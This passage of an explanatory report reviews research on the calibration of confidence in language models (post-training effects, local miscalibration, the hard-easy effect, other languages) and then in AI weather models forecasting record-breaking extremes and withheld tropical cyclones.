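The third way is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers mean the same thing, the confidence in that answer is 0.8. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups.

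A model's token probabilities can differ from the confidence percentages it states. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Once that text contains "the answer should be C", the token probability of C is close to one, however doubtful the reasoning was. For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, Michael and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to be higher than stated percentages and were usually slightly worse calibrated.

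A good calibration score also doesn't show that a confidence estimate depends on the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. One estimator reported only the chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the answer given. Its ECE was 0.01, and it ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 83% of the time. Such an estimator can pick out questions that need a human expert, but it can't identify the better of two answers to the same question because it gives both the same score.

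### What post-training changes

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large amount of text. The training score rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs, which favours calibration. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations followed by training that rewards preferred or correct answers.

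Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Each table cell gives the base model's value, then the post-trained version's. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy when confidence is at least 0.95 |
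|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 96% → 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 97% → 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 97% → 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 97% → 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 96% → 77% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 rose 10- to 35-fold. Part of that rise occurs because assistants give such high confidence more often. For Llama-3.1-8B, answers at that level rose from 1,444 to 5,592. The last column accounts for this, and the assistants' accuracy is still below the 95% implied by their confidence. Lower accuracy also contributes to the higher ECE. If nearly all of the Llama assistant's calibration error is overconfidence, its lost accuracy accounts for about 40% of the increase in ECE.

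The cause could be the changed weights or the chat format, which wraps each question in markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. To separate the two, the researchers also gave the assistants the same bare prompts as the base models. On Mistral-7B, the base model made 63 confident errors, while the assistant made 1,630 in chat format and 864 with bare prompts. The researchers attribute most of the effect to the weights. By the error counts, however, removing the chat format eliminated about half of the additional errors for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B.

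*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes another effect of the conversational format, citing a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that assistants are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. It also argues that benchmarks encourage guessing if they give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who optimise for the benchmark will train models to guess.

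Asking several times does not avoid the problem. In base models, semantic entropy ranked a correct answer as more certain than a wrong one 78% of the time, but Huang and colleagues found that this fell to 51% in the assistants, barely better than chance. When they sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, the same wrong answer kept recurring in 68% of cases.

Post-training need not harm calibration. The usual preference objective rewards an ever wider gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Huang and colleagues capped that gap and reduced a Mistral-7B assistant's confident errors by up to 35%. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further supervised fine-tuning restored calibration in Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning had damaged it. The fine-tuning data covered all seven benchmark tasks in the study, so this result provides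 little evidence about calibration on new tasks. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to correct the assistant's confidence without changing its answers.

### A map of local miscalibration

Base models are better calibrated on average, but opposite errors could still cancel out in that average. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed this cancellation in a synthetic experiment with three clusters, and also looked for such errors in twelve base language models. They chose base models partly because their confidence covers a wider range than that of assistants.

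Their method estimates a miscalibration field, which gives the size and direction of the calibration error for each input $x$:

$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,]$$

Here $f(X)$ is the model's confidence, and $Y$ is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A value of −0.2 means that the confidence is 20 percentage points too high for that input. A single question can't reveal this value, because its answer is simply right or wrong. The method therefore averages the residuals $r_i = y_i - f_i$ of similar questions:

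$$\hat{\delta}(x) = \frac{\sum_i K_i \, r_i}{\sum_i K_i}, \qquad K_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The function $\phi$ is a small neural network that turns each question into a point, and $K_i$ is a weight that shrinks with distance at a rate set by $\sigma$. Real estimates use many neighbours, but suppose a question has only three, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the model's confidence was 0.8 on each. If the model got the first two wrong and the third right, the residuals are −0.8, −0.8 and 0.2, and the estimate is (−0.8 − 0.4 + 0.1)/2 = −0.55.

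The estimate $\hat{\delta}(x)$ depends on which questions $\phi$ places close together. If a neighbourhood mixes overconfident and underconfident answers, their residuals cancel and the estimate is near zero. The researchers therefore train $\phi$ to maximise the average of $\hat{\delta}(x)^2$, which separates overconfident answers from underconfident ones. Isolating every question would also raise this average, but each estimate would then equal the question's own residual, which is mostly chance. To prevent this, they add a penalty when a neighbourhood's total weight falls below 20.

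The input to $\phi$ is the language model's internal state after processing the question. Without the training step, averaging over these raw states mostly showed general overconfidence and few differences between regions.

### Uneven calibration in twelve base models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested 12 language models on four datasets, which gives 48 model-dataset pairs. The models come from four families, with three sizes each, listed here in billions of parameters: Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8), Ministral 3 (3, 8 and 14), Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (1, 3 and 8) and Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12). MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams in many subjects, MedMCQA is a medical exam, and HH-RLHF contains pairs of chatbot responses, each marked with the response a person preferred.

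They called a region overconfident if the estimated field was below −0.05 and underconfident if it was above 0.05. They then used a smoothed ECE to compare the calibration error in the worse region with the error over the whole test set. In 18 of the 48 pairs, the worse region's error was at least 0.06 higher. Seven of these pairs were on HH-RLHF, six on MMLU, three on MedMCQA and two on MMLU-Pro.

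The paper states that the worst region held 41% of the test examples on average in these 18 pairs, but its estimates for the individual pairs average about 26% and range from 0.7% to 48%. The smallest region, for the 1B Gemma model on MMLU-Pro, contains fewer than ten questions. Most of the others are large enough to matter in practice.

The regions did not match obvious categories. On MMLU-Pro, each region for Qwen3-8B contained a mix of subjects, so an audit by subject would have missed much of the pattern. Dividing HH-RLHF into helpfulness and harmlessness questions did not capture the pattern either.

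A search for bad regions will find some by chance, so the researchers measured every region's error on test questions not used to train $\phi$. For six pairs, they also shuffled the outcomes in the training and validation data, repeated the whole search 20 times, and evaluated the resulting regions on the real test outcomes.

| Dataset and model | Excess error in worst region | Average after shuffling |
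|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Ministral 3 14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral 3 3B | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real excess was larger in every pair, and new runs from different random starting weights produced similar fields, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.98. The researchers chose these six pairs because they had already shown moderate or strong unevenness, so the check doesn't cover the weaker cases.

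For the two Qwen models, almost half of the excess remained after shuffling, probably because shuffling changes the outcomes but not the model's probabilities. $\phi$ can therefore still learn that high probabilities are too high and low ones too low. This could explain much of the pattern on HH-RLHF, where $f$ is the probability that the person preferred the first response. If a model is generally overconfident, that probability is too high when it is above 0.5 and too low when it is below 0.5, so both errors may come from overconfidence. In the multiple-choice datasets, $f$ is the confidence in the chosen answer, so a value that is too high means overconfidence and one that is too low means underconfidence.

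### Correcting confidence locally

The estimated field can also correct the model's confidence. Adding $\hat{\delta}(x)$ directly could push a probability above 1, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar scale the correction by the confidence's distance from 1 when the field is positive and from 0 when it is negative. With their strength setting at 1, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.92 if the field is +0.2 and 0.72 if it is −0.2.

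Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which do not use the content of the question, reduced the error over the whole test set but worked less consistently in the miscalibrated regions. They also often worsened calibration on questions that were already well calibrated. The local correction reduced the error in both kinds of miscalibrated region without harming the rest. The comparison is tilted toward the local method because its own field defined the regions, although the method was not fitted to the test outcomes. Its advantage over isotonic regression was largest where the field varied most.

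In several families, the field also varied more in larger models. The researchers suggest that capabilities grow unevenly, so confidence improves in some areas and not in others. With only three sizes per family, the evidence for a trend is weak. On HH-RLHF, the excess error in the worst region rose with size for Qwen3, from 0.083 to 0.101 and 0.132, but for Llama it rose from 0.011 to 0.106 and then fell to 0.002. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the trend continues in much larger commercial systems.

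### Hard tests and easy tests

Michael and colleagues tested stated confidence in eleven mostly commercial models. Five were reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Six were chat models: Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. The paper reports average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79%. Weighting the six tests equally lowers these figures to 80% and 73%, but confidence is still too high.

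The next table averages the eleven models' results on each test.

| Test | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 53% | 61% |
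| HaluEval | Judging answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% |

Models were underconfident on the two easiest tests and overconfident on the others. Psychologists have observed the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

The averages conceal large differences between models. The logic puzzles were hard for some models and easy for others. GPT-4o had 36% accuracy and 86% confidence, and Llama 3.1 70B had 38% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 97% accuracy and 98% confidence, while o3 had the same accuracy but only 82% confidence. On HaluEval, where the prompt presented each answer as the model's own, Claude Sonnet 4 had an average confidence of 96% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 60%.

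### The statistical objection

Part of the hard-easy effect can come from how researchers measure it. If they rank tests by a model's accuracy and then compare its overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) across them, the same accuracy figure determines both how hard a test looks and how overconfident the model looks on it. If the model is unlucky on a test, the test looks harder and the model looks more overconfident.

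Chance can't explain the largest gaps. LSAT-AR had only 86 usable questions, which gives GPT-4o's accuracy a standard error of about five percentage points, but the gap was 50 points.

The second part of the objection would remain even with more questions. Suppose a model gives every question a confidence of 70%. It has a 90% chance of answering each question in one half correctly and a 50% chance for each question in the other half, but nothing in the wording reveals which are which. The model is calibrated, because it is right 70% of the time overall. But if a researcher sorts the questions by their true difficulty, which Dawid's selection rule forbids, the model will be 20 points overconfident on the hard half and 20 points underconfident on the easy half.

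LifeEval avoids both problems because it sets the difficulty in advance. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model must also state the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a guess $k$, a radius $r$, a minimum age $a$ and a sex $s$, US life tables give the true probability:

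$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = P(k - r \le \text{age at death} \le k + r \mid \text{age at death} \ge a,\, s)$$

The difficulty of a question is one minus the highest value of $p$ that any guess could achieve. It can be judged from the prompt alone and doesn't depend on how well any model did. For example, it is easier to guess the age at death of an 80-year-old man to within 20 years than that of a 25-year-old man to within one year.

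The models were still overconfident at a radius of one year, where their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, and underconfident at 20 years, where the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. For each model, Michael and colleagues calculated how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the true probability, and a slope of 1 means that it hardly falls at all. The slope averaged 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. For Claude Haiku 3 it was 0.996, so its confidence stayed at about 80% whatever the radius.

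The objection about grouping by observed accuracy therefore does not apply to LifeEval, but two smaller doubts remain. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so random errors in a stated confidence tend to raise it when the true probability is near 0 and lower it when the true probability is near 1. This alone would produce a weak hard-easy effect, though hardly one large enough to turn 9.6% into 34.2%.

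Some models had also probably memorised the life tables. An automated judge found strong evidence of specific table values in 71% to 72% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but in none from Claude Haiku 3 or GPT-4o. The hard-easy effect persisted in responses without signs of memorisation. The contrast between reasoning and chat models is less certain, because only 35 to 45 such responses remained for each of the three reasoning models with the most memorisation. The two Claude Sonnet models, which had slopes of 0.18 and 0.33, are better evidence because they showed almost no strong signs of memorisation.

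### Newer models

Later models differ in the direction of their calibration errors. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured stated confidence on a small private set of multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Two models did better than the human tester, but newer models were not always better than older ones. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so the ranking does not measure calibration alone.

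*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all of its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. In that range, its confidence averaged about 98%, but about 82% of the answers were right. Such uniform confidence is also of little use for deciding which answers to check. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

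Errors were much larger on open research problems in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model gave each a probability in August 2026 and then worked on them until September 1. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they had already been solved or were badly stated.

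| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The model's stated probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but it found nine. All nine have computer-checked proofs, though some assume standard geometric facts. The statistical objection to the hard-easy effect doesn't apply, because the table groups the conjectures by stated probability, which was known beforehand. The model's choice of problems doesn't matter either, because a calibrated forecaster would remain calibrated on cases selected by its own forecasts.

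The probabilities were still useful for ranking. Of the 17 conjectures with a probability of at least 0.75, the model solved four, or 24%, compared with 7% of the other 70. The size of this advantage is uncertain because there were only nine successes. The campaign also had no fixed budget per problem, so nine out of 87 is not the success rate for any particular amount of work.

Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof. For instance, the conjecture with a probability of 0.90 reduced to a set of inequalities that the model could not prove.

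### English and other languages

The language of a question is known before the model answers, so an audit can fairly group questions by language. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 questions per language from MMMLU, a version of the MMLU exam in 15 languages prepared by human translators. They used the probability of the chosen answer letter as the confidence. The table compares English with the average of the other 14 languages. AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

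| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 23.1% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.1% | 26.2% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.1% | 13.7% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8% | 21.2% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Phi-4 | 20.5% | 27.1% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 20.7% | 26.8% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 34.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
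| Olmo 3 7B | 28.7% | 27.2% | 0.65 | 0.56 |

English had the lower ECE in every model except Olmo 3, which was poorly calibrated everywhere. The gap was smallest in Qwen3, whose training text covers 119 languages, and larger in Qwen2.5, whose text covers 29. On a second benchmark with 122 language variants, Llama 3 tended to have lower (better) Brier scores in languages more common on the web, with a rank correlation of −0.59.

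Some of the ECE figures are too high to be right under the usual definition, because a Brier score can never be lower than the square of the ECE. For Mistral-7B in Bengali, the study reports an ECE of 49.7%, whose square is 0.247, but a Brier score of 0.117. The calculation may have given every bin the same weight, which would let a few questions in a nearly empty bin dominate the result.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy is a safer way to compare languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gap was 2.5 percentage points in English and averaged 7 points in the other languages. The true ECE can't be lower than this gap, so calibration is probably worse outside English, but perhaps not five times worse. AUROC, which doesn't depend on bins, was better in English for all eight models.

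The direction of the error also varies. Llama 3 was underconfident in most other languages. In Japanese, for example, its accuracy was 43% and its average confidence was 24%. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English.

A single temperature helps more when a model needs roughly the same correction in every language, as Aya did, than when the correction differs by language, as it did for Llama 3. When Zhou and colleagues fitted one temperature for all languages together, Aya's Brier score fell from 0.305 to 0.238, but Llama 3's fell only from 0.230 to 0.226.

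Their own method corrects each language separately. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers normally read its confidence from the last one. In most languages other than English, layers shortly before the last gave better-calibrated confidence, possibly because the last layer is specialised for English. The method averages the probabilities from the layers that work best for each language. Combined with a separate temperature for each language, it lowered Llama 3's Brier score to 0.197 and Aya's to 0.219.

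The gap between languages also appeared when Llama 3 wrote out solutions to maths problems. When confidence was based on token probabilities, the ECE was 19% in English and 43% in other languages. When the researchers instead asked the model whether its proposed answer was correct and used the probability of "True" as the confidence, the ECE was 11% and 13%. They suspect that this second measure mostly reflects the English wording of the follow-up question, so it may not show that the model can judge its answers equally well in every language.

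Correcting each language separately requires labelled questions in that language. The method selected nearly the same layers with 500 questions per language as with 1,000, with an average overlap of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100, the overlap fell to 0.51, which is a problem for languages such as Yoruba that have few labelled questions.

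## AI weather models in record-breaking extremes

Weather forecasters have plenty of labelled outcomes because they can check every forecast within days, at points all over the globe, so learned weather models are some of the best-tested learned world models. They take the state of the atmosphere and return possible states a few hours later, as a world model in a safety proof would, but without any actions to account for. Physics-based models forecast the same days, which gives researchers a strong baseline.

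### Stepping the atmosphere forward

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that represents the atmosphere on a global 0.25-degree grid. Each grid point has six quantities at the surface and six more at each of 13 heights. The network takes the two latest states, 12 hours apart, and random noise, which it gradually refines into a plausible state 12 hours later. That output becomes an input to the next step, and 30 steps make a 15-day forecast. The model learned from 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts made by combining observations with a physics-based model.

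New noise produces a different forecast, and a set of these forecasts is called an ensemble. If 10 of the 50 forecasts in an ensemble exceed 40°C in a city on Thursday, the forecast probability of exceeding 40°C there that day is 20%.

In a calibrated ensemble, the real outcome looks like one more member. Suppose the $M$ members and the outcome all come from the same distribution, with variance $\sigma^2$. The squared error of the ensemble's average is then $\sigma^2(1 + 1/M)$ on average, because the outcome scatters around the true mean and so, to a smaller extent, does an average of $M$ members. Forecasters therefore compare spread and error with the ratio

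$$\frac{\text{spread of the members}}{\text{root mean square error of their average}} \times \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}.$$

A ratio of 1 is consistent with calibration, and a lower ratio indicates overconfidence. If 50 members have a typical spread of 1.4 K and their average has an error of 2 K, the ratio is 0.71. *Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) uses this formula for StormCast, a regional storm model, and finds that its five-member ensemble is overconfident.

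Like the ECE, the ratio can hide calibration errors that cancel. If the spread is 1 K and the error 2 K on half of all days, and the reverse on the other half, the ratio over all days is 1.

### Average performance

The usual measure of overall forecast quality is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome and is lower for better forecasts. Price and colleagues compared GenCast with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.4% of them, and its spread-error ratio was usually close to 1.

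*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced FGN, a successor to GenCast. FGN combines four separately trained networks and varies its forecasts by feeding 32 random numbers into the layers of each network. Its CRPS was 6.5% better than GenCast's on average, and its spread-error ratio was also close to 1. Google runs a version of GenCast as WeatherNext Gen (or WeatherGen) and a version of FGN as WeatherNext 2.

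*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) independently confirms the AI models' lead for temperature, using forecasts over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherGen's CRPS was 17% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherNext 2's was 25% better. The physics-based ensemble had a spread-error ratio of only 0.65 to 0.7 at short lead times. Wessel and colleagues also grouped forecasts by their spread, which is known beforehand. Both AI models remained well calibrated across the groups, except that WeatherGen was slightly overconfident when its spread was large.

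### Single forecasts of broken records

Extremes are too rare to influence these averages much, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested them separately in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first released in 2025). For each land grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the years most of the models were trained on. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though the same event often broke records in neighbouring cells.

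The comparison covered three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, and HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better than the AI models at almost all lead times, and the gap was widest in short-range forecasts.

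The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record. For two-day forecasts of heat records, Zhang and colleagues plot errors of roughly 2 to 5 K, with underprediction reaching about 5 K. They conclude that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

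All four systems issue a single forecast without probabilities. The study therefore measures error, and it can't show whether a model was overconfident.

### What selection by outcome can explain

Evaluating forecasts only on days that broke a record violates Dawid's rule against selection by outcome. It also rewards forecasters who always predict disaster, a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. Lerch and colleagues explain this problem using proper scores, which a forecaster optimises, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper, and scoring only the record days ranks forecasters the same way as giving all other days a weight of zero.

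Selecting days because they turned out extreme also makes errors grow with the size of the extreme. Suppose two-day forecasts can predict 90% of the variance of temperature at some place, and the rest is chance. If both parts follow bell curves, the best possible forecast is too low by an average of 1 K on days that turn out 10 K above normal, and by 1.5 K on days 15 K above normal, because chance pushed the temperature up on those days, on average. Underprediction that grows with the extreme therefore doesn't prove that there is a cap.

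In this example, however, each additional kelvin of heat adds only 0.1 K of error. Selection probably accounts for only part of an underprediction of several kelvin, unless the largest records cluster where weather is hard to predict.

Wessel and colleagues offer another possible explanation for why the AI models forecast too few records. Developers train models such as GraphCast to minimise squared error, so the models forecast the average of the possible futures, whereas HRES simulates one possible future. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow has an 80% chance of 36°C and a 20% chance of 42°C. The average is 37.2°C, so a model that forecasts the average will never predict a record. A simulation that produces 42°C 20% of the time will predict records as often as they occur.

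This doesn't explain why HRES also had smaller errors on record-breaking extremes. On days that reach 42°C, the random simulation shows 36°C four times out of five. Its forecasts are 4.8 K too low on average, the same as the average forecast, and its root mean square error is larger (5.4 K). HRES must have had another advantage. Wessel and colleagues found that the HRES forecast was above the average of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, while an ordinary member would be above it in about half. Possible reasons include HRES's finer resolution and the data used to check it.

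The results for record heat and cold depended heavily on the data used to check the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the European Centre's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid with the same reference for all models. On heat and cold records identified in ERA5, the three AI models had smaller two-day errors than HRES when all were scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when all were scored against the operational analysis. The wind result was more robust, as HRES was more accurate than the AI models on observed records under every combination of references.

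Zhang and colleagues recognised the dilemma and avoided it in a separate check, which used only cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record. HRES still did better. But they used a version of GraphCast tuned to the operational analysis and scored both models against that analysis, so the check doesn't show which reference to trust.

### A score that keeps the ordinary days

Threshold-weighted scores focus on extremes without discarding any days. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $z$, $y$ is the observed temperature and $r$ is the old record, the threshold-weighted CRPS is

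$$\int_r^\infty \bigl[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr]^2 \, dz,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the observed temperature is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The ordinary CRPS integrates over all temperatures, while this version ignores differences below the record. The threshold comes from historical data, so it doesn't depend on the outcome, and the score remains proper.

The table applies it to the example above, in which 20% of days reach 42°C and the others reach 36°C.

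| Forecast | Score on record days | Score on other days | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 42°C, 80% chance of 36°C | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Always 42°C | 0 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Always 36°C | 2.00 | 0 | 0.40 |

A forecaster who always predicts a record scores best on the days when records occur but worst over all days, where the calibrated forecast has the best average score. For forecasts that state a single value, *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) constructs scores that emphasise extremes.

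### Probabilistic models on the records of 2022

Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic AI models to have the same difficulty with record-breaking extremes, because these models learn from the same historical data. Later tests on heat contradict this, at least when the models are compared with physics-based forecasts.

Wessel and colleagues tested forecasts of heat records in 2022 against the operational analysis. They included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely issue raw forecasts. The table's first two rows cover forecasts three days ahead, and the last row covers lead times from half a day to five days.

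| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | Physics-based, corrected | Physics-based, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over the raw ensemble | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Records forecast per record observed | 1.03 | about 1.05 | 1.39 | 0.68 |
| Records hotter than every member | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

The second row measures calibration, because it compares all the forecast probabilities with the number of records that occurred. The raw physics-based ensemble gave records too little probability, while the two AI models gave them about the right probability. The last row includes only record days, so even a perfect ensemble would score worse there than on ordinary days.

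Van Velthoven and colleagues compared the physics-based ensemble with four AI models: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast. They scored the forecasts against ERA5. Two days ahead, all four AI models had better threshold-weighted scores than the ensemble, by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold records. At ten days, these advantages shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind, three of the AI models were 16–19% better than the ensemble at two days, but the small GenCast was 29% worse.

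A model's score can improve solely because it gives fewer false alarms. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in two-day heat forecasts came from cases in which no record was broken, while the other three models also improved on record-breaking cases. A better score also does not imply calibration. For wind speeds at least two standard deviations of the monthly extremes above the old record, WeatherNext 2's ten-day forecasts implied 5.3 times as many cases as occurred.

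The choice of reference data also affects these results. ERA5 had 622,799 record cases in 2022 and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to the operational analysis, the three models trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble at the heat record threshold, although most did better than it for larger exceedances. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, both tuned to the operational analysis, lost much of their advantage. They were worse than the physics-based ensemble at predicting three days ahead whether heat records would occur.

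Weather stations provide a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, while WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. But 50% to 52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. This is partly because the comparison includes only cases where a record occurred, and a forecast for a whole grid cell will also miss some local peaks. The raw ensembles are still likely to be too narrow for planning around the temperature at a particular site, such as a hospital.

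Heat forecasts therefore no longer support the general claim that AI models predict record-breaking events less well than physics-based models, but both studies cover only one year. The evidence for wind is mixed.

### Calibration by place

A model can also be well calibrated globally but miscalibrated in some regions. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) examined how often 90% intervals from three probabilistic models contained the outcome five days later. For surface temperature, GenCast's intervals needed large corrections over the Andes and India, as did the intervals from AIFS-ENS, the European Centre's AI ensemble, over central Africa. These are failures of conditional calibration because location is known when the forecast is made.

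Asch and colleagues also report lower coverage on days above the 95th percentile of past weather, but that result is hard to interpret. In a stable climate, a forecaster who always gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of past weather has 90% coverage overall but 0% on those days.

The remedy adjusts the interval at each grid point as outcomes arrive. When an outcome falls outside the interval, later intervals widen. When it falls inside, they narrow by a ninth as much, so the width settles where nine in ten outcomes fall inside. It took only days for average coverage to come within one percentage point of the target. The mathematical guarantee doesn't extend to extremes, because intervals that are slightly too wide on ordinary days can offset ones that are too narrow before a heatwave.

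### Cyclones withheld from training

A local record may not be new to a global model, because the model is trained on data from many places. For example, a temperature never seen in London may be common in Madrid. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI model that issues single forecasts, to test how it handles events with no precedent anywhere in that data.

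Cyclones with lower air pressure at their centre are stronger. The researchers removed every moment from 1979 to 2015 when sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and 25% of the data. They trained five networks on the remaining data and, for comparison, five on the full data and five on a set of the same reduced size that kept all the strong cyclones. They tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

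The networks whose training data included strong cyclones forecast the intensification fairly well but somewhat underestimated it. Forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a cyclone already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. They were about as accurate as the other networks on global weather and weaker cyclones, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

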